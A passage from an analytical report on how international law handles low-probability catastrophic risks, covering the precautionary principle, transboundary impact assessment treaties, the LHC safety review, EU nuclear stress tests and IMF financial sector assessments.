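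The 2025 resolution of the Institute of International Law uses almost the same definition for areas outside national jurisdiction and adds long-term impacts. Neither text defines "low" or "disastrous" numerically. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a regional disaster is probably covered, but it is unclear whether a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction is.

### Why the law does not ask for a number

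Multiplying probability by harm looks like a way to settle such cases. Suppose a government can deal with only one of two dangers. The first has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a billion people, so its expected toll is 100,000 deaths. The second has a 50% chance of killing 100,000 people, for an expected toll of 50,000. By this measure, the government should deal with the first danger, even though it will almost certainly never happen.

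If the first probability is really 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 10,000 and the second danger becomes five times as important as the first. The two dangers are equally important at 1 in 20,000, so their order reverses if the original estimate was too high by little more than a factor of two.

Long records help prevent large errors in estimating the probability of car accidents or floods. For something that has never happened, the estimate comes from a model or expert judgement, and two careful experts could easily differ by a factor of ten or more. The government's choice would then depend on the least reliable figure in the calculation, and each side in a legal dispute could find an expert whose figure supported its case.

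The law has good reason to ask for plausible indications of danger instead of a numerical probability. Even if judges can't agree on a probability, they can examine whether a known mechanism could cause the harm, whether researchers have observed part of it in a laboratory, or whether something similar has nearly happened before. Requiring a number would also encourage governments to treat any danger without one as having zero probability.

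Plausible indications of a danger show that it deserves attention, but not how much. A government with a limited budget still has to compare dangers, and a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If experts put the chance of killing a billion people anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is between 10,000 and a million deaths. If another danger has an expected toll of 50,000 deaths, which falls within that range, the government cannot tell from the calculation which is worse.

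Expected deaths may also be the wrong measure. Sunstein offers a choice between losing $20 for certain and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble is slightly cheaper on average, at $19.80, but most people would rather lose the $20, for the same reason that they buy insurance. The case for this attitude is stronger when lives are at stake worldwide. After 100,000 deaths, most of the world could still help the survivors and rebuild. After a billion deaths it might not be able to, and expected deaths don't account for that difference.

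### Can precaution guide a decision?

Sunstein's main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a government that must avoid anything not yet shown to be safe can neither permit an activity nor ban it.

A dispute over bird flu research shows why the strong version of the precautionary principle is hard to apply. In 2011 scientists engineered the H5N1 virus to spread easily between ferrets. Wilson reports that many scientists argued the work was necessary to prepare a remedy in case the virus mutated naturally. Critics feared that the engineered virus would escape or that someone malicious would make a similar one. Because either allowing or banning the work might lead to a pandemic, the strong version would require the researchers to prove that their work was safe,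 and anyone who wanted a ban to prove that the world could safely do without the knowledge.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, assume nature is safer than technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is.

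A defender of strong precaution could reply that the principle applies only to people who create new hazards, not to governments that restrict those hazards. This would remove the contradiction, but the defender would have to explain why deaths for lack of a vaccine should count for less than deaths from a laboratory leak.

Wiener has long argued that measures against one risk often increase another, so governments should compare all of the risks and look for measures that reduce several at once. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Japan closed most of its nuclear plants. IISD considers that the closures most likely prevented serious damage, but Japan then imported more fossil fuels, which raised energy prices and greenhouse gas emissions. Governments also differ in which risks they worry about. Wiener and Michael Rogers found that Europe had been more cautious than the United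 States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood.

Trade-offs are a reason to examine a measure's side effects before adopting it, but they don't justify doing nothing, which also has side effects. However, comparing all the risks brings back the problem of missing probabilities, and an industry can keep raising new side effects for the regulator to study.

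Sunstein later proposed narrower rules in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it. When catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst outcomes. One of his reasons is that politicians tend to put off measures that cost money now but bring benefits only much later. This approach avoids the paralysis in ordinary cases, because most regulations do not themselves threaten a catastrophe. It does less to resolve the bird flu dispute, where both sides feared a pandemic.

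The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more abstract objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He listed conditions that any reasonable decision rule should meet, and proved that no version of the precautionary principle could meet them all when an option might have fatal results. A rule that always prefers the option less likely to end in catastrophe illustrates the underlying tension. It would forbid a medical programme that saved a million lives a year but raised the chance of a catastrophe by one in a trillion. Anyone who finds this absurd accepts that a large enough benefit can outweigh a small enough risk, and so that precaution alone cannot settle the choice.

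Peterson's proof is a serious problem for using the precautionary principle to rank options from best to worst, but legal versions of the principle mostly do not rank them. The due-diligence rule requires a government to investigate plausible dangers and take appropriate measures, but lets the government choose the measures. Peterson later suggested that the principle should guide what decision-makers believe, not what they do.

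Daniel Steel, another philosopher, defended precaution as a rule for action in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Steel's central idea, proportionality, has two parts. Consistency means that a government may not adopt a precaution that the same version of the principle, with the same standards of evidence and harm, would also condemn. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the remaining precautions.

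In the bird flu case, consistency would rule out a complete ban if there were equally plausible evidence that the ban would leave the world defenceless against a natural pandemic. It would allow a rule confining the work to a few very secure laboratories, which would make an escape less likely without plausibly causing a disaster. Steel's reply answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis whenever such a middle course exists. If every option plausibly led to catastrophe, the government would have to require stronger evidence or graver harm before ruling an option out, until at least one was allowed. It would then be comparing how likely and how bad the outcomes were, as Sunstein and Wiener wanted from the start.

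### Keeping out imaginary disasters

If severity could make up for any lack of evidence, anyone could block a new machine by imagining a way for it to destroy the world. Some versions of the precautionary principle come close to allowing this. Sunstein quotes a declaration by a 1990s conference on Europe's seas, under which "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is enough to stop it if the worst case is serious enough.

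Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size has the same weakness. If a critic says that an experiment might kill all eight billion people on Earth, even a one-in-a-million chance gives an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, and nobody can prove that the chance is smaller. The safeguard is to require a plausible indication of danger before the government has to act, and to set that threshold without regard to how severe the alleged harm is. Once the threshold is met, severity affects how much the government has to do. Even the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein attacks requires a minimum of scientific plausibility.

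The International Law Commission's test of what a properly informed observer could have foreseen serves a similar purpose. Under this test, a danger does not count merely because someone fears it, and a company cannot escape the rules because it underestimated or did not know about the danger.

Matching the response to the evidence limits the harm from false alarms. If a weak claim meets the threshold, the government may have to pay for a study, but it does not have to shut down an industry. Steel's consistency test also helps, because people can invent disasters that a ban might cause as easily as ones the activity might cause.

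These safeguards will sometimes exclude a real danger, because the newest hazards tend to have the fewest indications. They also depend on who decides what is plausible, which was the problem in the collider dispute. A treaty can reduce this problem by giving the decision to scientists who have no stake in the project and requiring them to publish their reasons.

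## Assessing an activity before it is allowed

An impact assessment is a study of an activity's likely effects that a government must obtain before allowing the activity. People who could prevent a plausible danger often first learn of it from an assessment. The United States made assessments compulsory for major federal projects in 1970, and most countries now have similar laws. Several treaties require assessments for projects that may cause harm abroad, but the government that approves the project still controls nearly every step.

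### The six steps

Suppose a company wants to release microbes engineered to eat plastic into a river that runs into a neighbouring country. The authorities first screen the project to decide whether it needs a full assessment. Most laws give them a list of project types, a threshold for the size of the effects, or both. A government has the most freedom at this stage, because the process ends if it judges the effects to be minor. Lists also go out of date, and one written before such microbes existed would not include them.

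The next step is scoping, in which the authorities decide which effects, area and period the study will cover and which alternatives it will compare. A five-year study of water quality near the release site would be cheap, but it could not detect damage the microbes cause to crops downstream.

The company then normally pays for the study and hires the consultants who write it. International law sets few standards for their work. The International Court of Justice lets each state decide what an assessment must contain, but the state must consider the project's size and likely harm, and exercise due diligence.

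The government must also notify the countries that may be affected, send them the documents and consult them. It initially judges which countries those are, and it may be able to withhold commercial or military secrets. This is a large exception for catastrophic risks, since many of the most dangerous technologies involve such secrets.

Neighbouring states can object to a project but cannot veto it. The government must consider the assessment in its final decision, but most assessment laws let it approve a project even when the assessment predicts serious damage. The separate duty to prevent harm still applies, and approving a project despite such a prediction would be good evidence that the government had not been diligent.

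The last step is monitoring, which compares what happens with what the study predicted. In *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991), Ralf Buckley checked numerical predictions against later measurements. The predictions were 44% accurate on average, and 33% accurate where the damage was worse than expected. If monitoring shows that a factory is doing more damage than predicted, its owners can install better filters, but with self-spreading microbes it would mostly record harm that nobody could reverse.

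### Espoo, Antarctica and the high seas

States in Europe and North America negotiated the Espoo Convention in 1991 for projects with effects across a border. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the current text as *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017). A country must assess a project that is on the convention's list and is "likely" to cause significant harm in another member country. It must notify that country no later than it informs its own public, and give people on both sides of the border an equivalent chance to comment. If the notified country declines to take part or does not reply by the deadline, most of these duties lapse.

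Under the convention, a neighbouring state that has not been notified of a project can demand information about it. If the two governments disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can refer the question to an inquiry commission. Romania did so over a Ukrainian shipping canal in the Danube delta, and in 2006 the commission found that significant harm was likely. But the commission's findings are only advisory, and the procedure covers only listed projects unless both governments agree to apply the convention to others.

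The deciding government must take "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the consultations, and give reasons for its final decision. The UNECE convention excludes impacts that are exclusively global. A neighbouring state could therefore invoke it over fallout from a reactor, but probably not over a project whose only danger was global.

The environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, also from 1991, sets three levels of assessment. An activity can go ahead if its likely impact is less than "minor or transitory". If the impact is likely to be minor or transitory, the government planning or authorising the activity must prepare an initial evaluation. If the impact is likely to be greater, the government must prepare a comprehensive evaluation, publish it in draft and send the draft to every other party. The treaty's members must have a chance to discuss the draft before the activity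 begins, though this cannot delay a decision by more than 15 months.

The protocol does not define "minor" or "transitory", and each government chooses the tier for its own activities. In Australia, the environment minister or a delegate decides, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Environmental impact assessment key steps*. Australia requires at least a preliminary assessment, which takes about three months, for every proposed activity. Tiers are a better model than Espoo for new kinds of danger because an activity does not have to be on a list to be assessed.

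The newest assessment procedure is in the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (BBNJ), also called the High Seas Treaty, which took effect on 17 January 2026 and covers the high seas and the deep seabed outside national control. According to the International Union for Conservation of Nature's *From Entry into Force to Early Implementation* (2026), a government must screen any planned activity that may have more than a minor or transitory effect, or whose effects are "unknown or poorly understood". It must then carry out a full assessment if the activity might cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment.

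The phrase "unknown or poorly understood" builds precaution into the screening stage. Under the BBNJ agreement, thin evidence is a reason to look more closely, whereas under Espoo a government can cite it as a reason to think harm is not likely. The phrase does not guarantee a full assessment, because the government still decides whether the second threshold is met.

In 2022 negotiators still could not agree who would be responsible for decisions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). The finished treaty gives the decision to the state with jurisdiction or control over the activity, but requires that state to publish draft and final reports, decisions and monitoring results. If the state decides that no assessment is needed, any other party can register its concerns with that state and with a new Scientific and Technical Body, which can publish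 recommendations.

| | Espoo Convention | Antarctic protocol | BBNJ agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment required when | A listed project is likely to cause significant cross-border harm | The impact is likely to be more than minor or transitory | The activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes |
| Who decides whether to assess | The country of origin | The government responsible for the activity | The state with jurisdiction or control |
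| Outside check | An inquiry commission can advise on whether harm is likely | Other parties can comment on the draft | A scientific body can make recommendations |
| Who approves the activity | The country of origin | The government responsible for the activity | The state with jurisdiction or control |

The BBNJ agreement has gained members quickly, growing from 88 parties in early April 2026 to 100 on 23 September, after six countries joined within a week, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). Its institutions have developed more slowly. At a preparatory meeting in March and April, delegates agreed on how to bring the treaty's information-sharing website into operation, but not on the terms of reference for its subsidiary bodies. They left impact assessment to the first conference of the parties, which the meeting's co-chairs recommended holding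 from 11 to 22 January 2027.

In late November, marine scientists were still asking the parties to set up the Scientific and Technical Body at that conference, in the Marine Conservation Institute letter *Scientists Call for Effective BBNJ Protected and Conserved Areas* (2026). The duty to assess already binds the parties, but the permanent body meant to question a refusal to assess has no members. The treaty provides for interim arrangements, which IUCN said in March needed further work. IUCN also thought that guidelines on assessment and cumulative effects could wait for later conferences. Until then, each government has to interpret the thresholds for itself.

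Another gap in the BBNJ system is that a government need not carry out a new assessment if it judges for itself that one already required by another international body is equivalent.

### The customary duty to assess

Under customary law, even states that have joined none of these treaties must assess some projects. The International Court of Justice recognised this duty in the *Pulp Mills* dispute between Argentina and Uruguay (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*).

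The Court said that an environmental assessment "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" where a proposed industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. It also said that the assessment must come before the project; the Climate Litigation Database quotes both passages. Requiring an assessment when harm "may" occur sets a lower threshold than Espoo, which requires one when harm is "likely". But the Court let states determine the content of their assessments, and it rejected Argentina's complaints that Uruguay had not properly considered other sites or consulted local people.

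In 2015 the Court applied the rule in two joined cases about the San Juan River, which runs along part of the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Nicaragua had dredged the river, and Costa Rica had built a road beside it. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, the Court considered the dredging programme too limited to create a risk of significant harm to Costa Rica. Nicaragua therefore did not have to assess the programme, and so had no duty to notify and consult Costa Rica.

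The road did carry such a risk. Costa Rica had produced several studies of it, but the International Court of Justice ruled that they did not count because they were done after construction had begun. Costa Rica had therefore broken its duty to assess the risk, but not its substantive duty to prevent harm (press release on *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, International Court of Justice, 2015).

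The remedy was slight, as the Court considered its declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully to be sufficient. It also declined to examine whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua under general international law, because Costa Rica had not carried out the assessment that would have come first. A government that skips the assessment may therefore be held responsible for one breach instead of two.

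The cases also show that the duty to assess is circular, because a state must assess a project only if there is a risk of significant harm, but it may need an assessment to discover that risk. The Court addressed this by requiring a state to check for such a risk before starting a project. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea further limited states' freedom to decide in its 2024 climate opinion. The law firm Fietta's *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties* reports that the tribunal said the decision to assess must rest on an "objective determination based on facts and scientific knowledge", and that precaution may restrict a state's discretion.

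The International Court of Justice extended the rule in its own 2025 climate opinion, describing the duty in *Pulp Mills* as one expression of "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment". The assessment must suit the kind of risk. For greenhouse gases, a state may reasonably use general procedures that cover many activities at once, since no single power station changes the climate much. It must still assess particularly significant projects individually, using the best available science. These assessments might have to include downstream effects, such as the emissions from burning a new field's oil.

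States must also assess the cumulative effects of their own acts and of planned activities under their control. This matters for any danger that many small decisions create together. If a hundred laboratories each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of releasing a dangerous virus, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is close to one in ten. Assessors who looked at each laboratory separately might judge every risk tolerable. They would see the total only by assessing the whole programme, and even that assessment would be incomplete if half of the laboratories were in other countries.

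The Court was more hesitant about notification, finding that due diligence only "sometimes" requires a state to notify and consult others. The duty applies when planned activities create a risk of significant harm and consultation is necessary to decide how to prevent it. The Court considered notification and consultation particularly appropriate for activities that significantly affect collective efforts on climate change, such as a new policy on extracting fossil fuels. A similar argument could apply to other shared dangers, but the opinion concerns environmental harm, and no court has yet extended its reasoning to them.

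### Whether assessments change decisions

*The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness* (2004), a research review by Matthew Cashmore and colleagues, concluded that assessments had only a limited influence on whether authorities approved projects and on how developers designed them. A main reason was that assessments were poorly integrated with the decision. Officials read the report alongside other material, often after the developer had settled on a site and a design.

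The Antarctic record is more discouraging. The Madrid Protocol's comprehensive evaluations are among the most demanding in international law, yet Alan Hemmings and Lorne Kriwoken's *High Level Antarctic EIA under the Madrid Protocol* (2010) found no activity that the process had stopped. The parties comment on each other's drafts, but they also run research stations and may want lenient comments on their own.

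These studies probably understate the effect of assessments. A developer who expects an assessment may drop the worst option before applying, and nobody records the projects that were never submitted. Researchers also cannot see how the same official would have decided the same case without a report. The evidence fits the view that an assessment can improve a project that a government intends to approve, but seldom makes the government refuse it. That may be enough for an ordinary road, but when an activity could cause a global catastrophe, refusal is sometimes the only safeguard that would work.

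### The Large Hadron Collider

The best-documented case of people asking for an assessment of a risk to the whole world concerns the Large Hadron Collider, which began operating in 2008. CERN, the European physics laboratory, runs it under the border between France and Switzerland. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

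CERN organised the assessment itself. A study group reported in 2003 that there was no danger, and a second group updated the work in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). Four of the second group's five members were CERN physicists. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council then endorsed the report.

The main argument in the 2008 report was that cosmic rays had already caused collisions like the collider's without destroying the Earth. These fast particles from space strike the Earth with energies as high as the collider's or higher. Over the planet's lifetime, they have produced at least as many such collisions as a hundred thousand complete runs of the collider's programme. Theory also predicts that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once.

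Critics of the cosmic-ray argument replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it would pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams colliding head-on might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to capture. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this objection in 2008 by calculating that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. Astronomers can see stars of this kind that have survived for very long periods, so black holes of the dangerous type cannot exist. This was a much better argument than relying on the untested theory that black holes evaporate.

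Critics of the Large Hadron Collider also failed to stop it in court, and none of the courts examined the physics in any depth. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii in 2008, relying on the US environmental assessment law and the precautionary principle. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the project, too little to make it a major federal action. An appeals court held in 2010 that the plaintiffs had shown no credible threat of harm and so had no right to sue. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to stop the collider, and Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint in 2010.

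Arvidsson points to jurisdiction as another barrier, besides the difficulty of the science and the lack of an agreed probability. CERN is an international organisation with legal immunities, so a national court may have no authority over it.

The treaties would not have helped much either. Espoo's list does not include particle accelerators. Even if it did, the convention covers only likely impacts and excludes those that are exclusively global. Physicists consider an accelerator disaster virtually impossible, and its effects would arguably be exclusively global. The International Law Commission's definition of risk, which includes a low probability of disastrous harm, fits the case better, as does the BBNJ agreement, which covers poorly understood effects. But both would have left the first judgement to the governments paying for the accelerator.

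Self-assessment is hard to avoid in a field this specialised. Experts who work for a project, or hope to use its results, may be honest and still struggle to imagine that their life's work could be dangerous. The endorsement from outside scientists helped, but most of them were also physicists.

A safety report can also be wrong, which matters most when the risk it reports is tiny. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg divide the total risk into two parts. The first is the risk if the report's argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

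Suppose a report estimates the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand contains a fatal error, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in 10,000. The possibility of error then adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. Checking whether the argument is sound might therefore change the total much more than making the calculation more precise.

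Experts can make errors when they assess an activity in advance. In 1954 American scientists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

Several independent safety arguments give better protection than one. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The collider's defenders had at least three arguments, based on cosmic rays, dense stars and evaporation, but these were not fully independent because they shared some authors and some physics. The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to discuss the question if the planet had been destroyed. The dense-star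 argument doesn't have this weakness, because people on Earth could still notice if white dwarfs were missing.

Arvidsson proposes a legal procedure in which reviewers would judge how reliable a safety assessment is, without deciding how probable the disaster is or which theory is correct. They would look for "deficiency factors", which are reasons to think the assessment is not yet as reliable as it should be. Some concern the science, such as a weak theoretical basis or faulty work. Others concern the scientists and their organisation, such as bias, outside influence, or a failure to take the danger seriously.

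A reviewer without a physics degree could check many of these. For example, in 1999, experts reviewing an American collider regarded black holes as far out of reach. Two years later, theorists suggested that the more powerful European machine might produce them in large numbers if space had extra dimensions. A judge could not say which view was right, but could see that a theory central to the safety case had recently changed, and ask for an argument that did not depend on it.

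The procedure could operate in the courts, in a new international agency or in an existing organisation. A finding of unreliability would not automatically ban the activity. Arvidsson designed the procedure mainly for accidents that might cause human extinction, but it would also suit lesser catastrophes.

The proposal's weakness is that almost every assessment at the edge of science has some of these deficiencies, since the experts nearly always have an interest in the field and the theories are nearly always incomplete. A strict reviewer could find fault with any new experiment, while a lenient one would approve the work that most needed checking. The proposal also leaves open what should happen after a reviewer finds a serious fault. The most practical answer is probably to delay the activity while people outside the project try to refute the safety argument. A delay would have done little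 harm in the collider's case but would do far more for a vaccine during an epidemic, so a treaty would need to set a time limit, as the Antarctic protocol does.

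## Testing existing systems against extreme events

An impact assessment predicts how a project would affect its surroundings, whereas a stress test examines how an earthquake, recession or epidemic would affect a system already in use. A government can refuse a proposed reactor fairly easily, but closing a working one is harder because people rely on its electricity and its owner has a licence and a large investment to defend. A bad stress test result therefore usually leads to repairs, with closure as a last resort.

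A legal rule on stress tests has to settle the scenario, the pass mark, who does the testing, whether the results become public and what happens after a failure. Suppose a treaty required every country to test whether its hospitals could cope with a severe epidemic, but left these points open. A government could pick a mild epidemic, let its own health ministry mark the test and call any result satisfactory. If it kept the results secret, nobody outside the government could correct it, and if failure had no consequences, it could fail the test and still avoid the expense of building more wards.

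### The European nuclear stress tests

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Two weeks later, EU leaders asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), made up of national officials, designed the tests together with the European Commission, the EU's executive.

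The tests covered three subjects, which ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012) describes in detail. The first was earthquakes, floods and extreme weather. The second was the loss of electrical power, of the "ultimate heat sink" (the sea, river or air that carries away a reactor's heat), or of both. The third was how staff would manage a severe accident.

Reviewers considered these situations regardless of how probable they were, according to *The European stress tests*, an account by Germany's environment ministry. An operator could not dismiss a total loss of power as too unlikely. This avoids much of the argument over missing probabilities, because engineers can calculate how long a plant would withstand a power loss without knowing how often one would occur.

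The most useful question was about cliff edges, points at which slightly worse conditions cause a sudden loss of safety. If a wall protects a plant against a five-metre flood, testing the plant against a four-metre flood shows only that it passes. Raising the water level until something fails might show that the emergency generators flood at 5.1 metres, and that moving them uphill would help more than thickening the wall. ENSREG found that very few national reports assessed cliff edges for natural hazards as it had asked, possibly because time was short.

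Seventeen countries took part voluntarily: the 14 EU members with operating plants, Switzerland, Ukraine, and Lithuania, which was dismantling its plant. The tests covered the 132 reactors then operating at 58 sites in the EU, according to the European Commission's *comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012). They also covered 13 EU reactors that had since closed, 15 reactors in Ukraine and five in Switzerland.

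Operators assessed their own plants between June and October 2011, and national regulators reviewed the results by the end of the year. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries then examined the regulators' reports and asked over 2,000 questions. No reviewer assessed their own country. Teams of eight spent three or four days in each country and visited a plant of their choice. The national regulator could comment on the draft report, but the visiting team had the final say. ENSREG published the national reports and the reviews.

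The regulators concluded that no plant needed to close for technical reasons, and the Commission had no power to decide otherwise. But nearly every plant needed improvements. At four reactors in two countries, operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power, cooling or both. Ten reactors had no earthquake-measuring instruments on site. In many cases, operators had still not made changes that countries agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Regulators had tolerated those gaps for decades under ordinary supervision, which is the best evidence that the tests were worth doing. The Commission put the cost of upgrades at €30 million to €200 million per reactor, or €10 billion to €25 billion in all.

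Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that the stress tests ignored ageing and design faults. A companion briefing, Greenpeace's *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012), questioned whether all the national regulators were independent enough to judge their own industries. A separate group considered terrorist attacks, but only for the EU as a whole, not plant by plant. Nobody tested evacuation plans, although 47 plants had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres. Austria, which has no nuclear power, abstained when ENSREG approved the peer review, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight*.

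### Upgrades and the 2014 directive

Each country drew up an action plan, and the Commission wanted the vast majority of the work done by 2015. By 2022, countries had carried out most of their actions, but several were behind schedule, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2022). Some of the unfinished work was important, such as emergency control centres, extra cooling and backup power. The European Commission's *Nuclear safety* page says that ENSREG issued its last planned summary in 2024 but still monitors countries with unfinished work.

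After Fukushima, French engineers designed a "hardened safety core", a set of equipment meant to keep working when everything else has failed. The work will take almost three decades. The French regulator, ASNR, expects the upgrades that complete the core to continue until 2040 on the last of the country's 1,300-megawatt reactors. The programme involves several hundred changes to the reactors, too many for the shutdown each has every ten years, so ASNR (2025) has separated urgent changes from those that can wait.

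*Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (Council of the European Union, 2014) made part of the system binding in the EU. Operators must reassess the safety of each installation at least every ten years. At least every six years, member states must also coordinate national assessments of one safety topic, invite each other to review them, publish the main results and follow up on the findings. The first of these reviews began in 2017 and covered ageing, one of the subjects Greenpeace had complained was missing. The second covered fire protection, but ENSREG (2023) reported that a lack of experts reduced its scope for some installations.

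The directive also sets an objective for plants to avoid radioactive releases that would leave too little time for off-site emergency measures, or that would be too large for those measures to be limited in area or time. The objective applies in full to plants first licensed for construction after 14 August 2014. Older plants need only make "reasonably practicable" improvements towards it.

Nobody has defined "reasonably practicable", and none of the governments that reported to the Commission explained how they decided what qualified. Some operators had only recently installed devices to remove hydrogen or filter vented gas, while others with similar reactors had had them for decades. According to EUbusiness, the case for a flexible objective is that fixed technical requirements would quickly become obsolete and might discourage operators from going further.

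EU law therefore requires governments to test and to publish the results, and the Commission can bring proceedings against those that don't. It had already brought proceedings against 12 countries for adopting the previous directive late. But the 2014 directive does not specify which scenarios to test, and it lets each national regulator decide when a plant's results are bad enough to close it.

### The failed amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety

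In December 2013, Switzerland proposed adding a similar objective to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which had 77 parties. The proposed paragraph would have required countries to design and build new plants so as to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". Its second sentence would have applied the same objectives to existing plants, which included hundreds of reactors, in order to identify improvements.

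The parties met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and concluded that they could not reach consensus on the amendment. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Summary Report* (2015), they instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, a set of principles "to guide them, as appropriate". New plants are to meet an objective close to the Swiss one. Existing plants are to have regular safety assessments and any improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

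The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015) reports that diplomats blamed the United States for derailing the amendment, while the amendment's opponents argued that it would stall in national parliaments. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, thought that many countries also feared the cost of refitting old plants, according to Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). elEconomista's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* noted beforehand that a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. But the parties chose to proceed by consensus, and the conference's president, Rafael Grossi, warned against splitting them between two sets of rules.

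Wanner nevertheless called the result a success in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a statement from the regulator ENSI. The claim has some merit, because the parties undertook to report on how they apply the principles, and other parties can question them at the convention's regular review meetings. But a government that ignores the declaration faces only this questioning, whereas it could be taken to court for ignoring the EU directive, which has much the same aims.

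### The IMF's financial sector assessments

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in financial trouble, has examined countries' financial systems since 1999 through its Financial Sector Assessment Program. A team judges how well a country supervises its banks and prepares for their failure, and it runs stress tests. A typical scenario combines a deep recession with falling house prices. The team estimates how much the banks would lose and whether they would have enough capital left. These tests have a clearer pass mark than the nuclear ones, because regulators already set minimum capital levels.

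The IMF's financial-sector assessments were voluntary at first, and the United States had not completed one when its housing market collapsed. In 2010 the IMF made them mandatory every five years for the 25 jurisdictions whose financial sectors mattered most to the rest of the world. It raised the number to 29 in 2013 and to 47 in 2021. Of those 47, 32 have an assessment every five years and 15 every ten. The IMF did not need a new treaty, because its members had already agreed to let it monitor their economic policies. These governments must accept the assessment, but they can reject its advice, and the IMF needs their consent to publish the report.

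The IMF's assessments did badly before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2006 an IMF team reported that Ireland's major banks had enough capital to absorb a range of shocks. Ireland had to guarantee the banks' debts in 2008 and needed an international rescue in 2010. In August 2008 IMF staff wrote that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, although the staff also saw serious risks. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed that October.

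Other financial stress tests had the same problem. Rodrigo Alfaro and Mathias Drehmann, in *Macro Stress Tests and Crises* (2009), compared past banking crises with scenarios a tester could have drawn from each country's earlier history, and found that the real downturn was often worse. Claudio Borio, Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis, in *Stress-Testing Macro Stress Testing* (2012), knew of no such test that had identified the growing dangers before 2008. They thought the tests were better suited to managing a crisis than to predicting one.

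In early 2009, American regulators stress-tested 19 large banks and published the results for each. They told ten of the banks to raise about $75 billion in total, with government money available if investors refused. European regulators stress-tested 91 banks in 2010 and failed only seven. The two largest Irish banks passed, but Ireland asked for a rescue four months later.

Most of this evidence predates the mandatory assessments, which also draw on the lessons of 2008. If a supervisor averted a crisis by strengthening a bank on the IMF's advice, researchers would have no crisis to count. It is unclear how many weaknesses the present programme catches.

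### Health preparedness scores and COVID-19

The International Health Regulations require states to maintain core capacities, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. Every year, governments score their own capacities and report the results to the WHO. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the WHO added the voluntary Joint External Evaluation in 2016. A country first scores itself, then discusses the evidence with visiting experts and agrees with them on a score from one to five for each indicator. Both exercises are closer to an inventory than to a stress test, because they check whether a country has certain capacities without simulating a particular epidemic.

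The Global Health Security Index, a private ranking published in October 2019, just before the pandemic, scored 195 countries out of 100 using public information. The average score was 40.2. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both later had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than New Zealand, which ranked 35th with 54.

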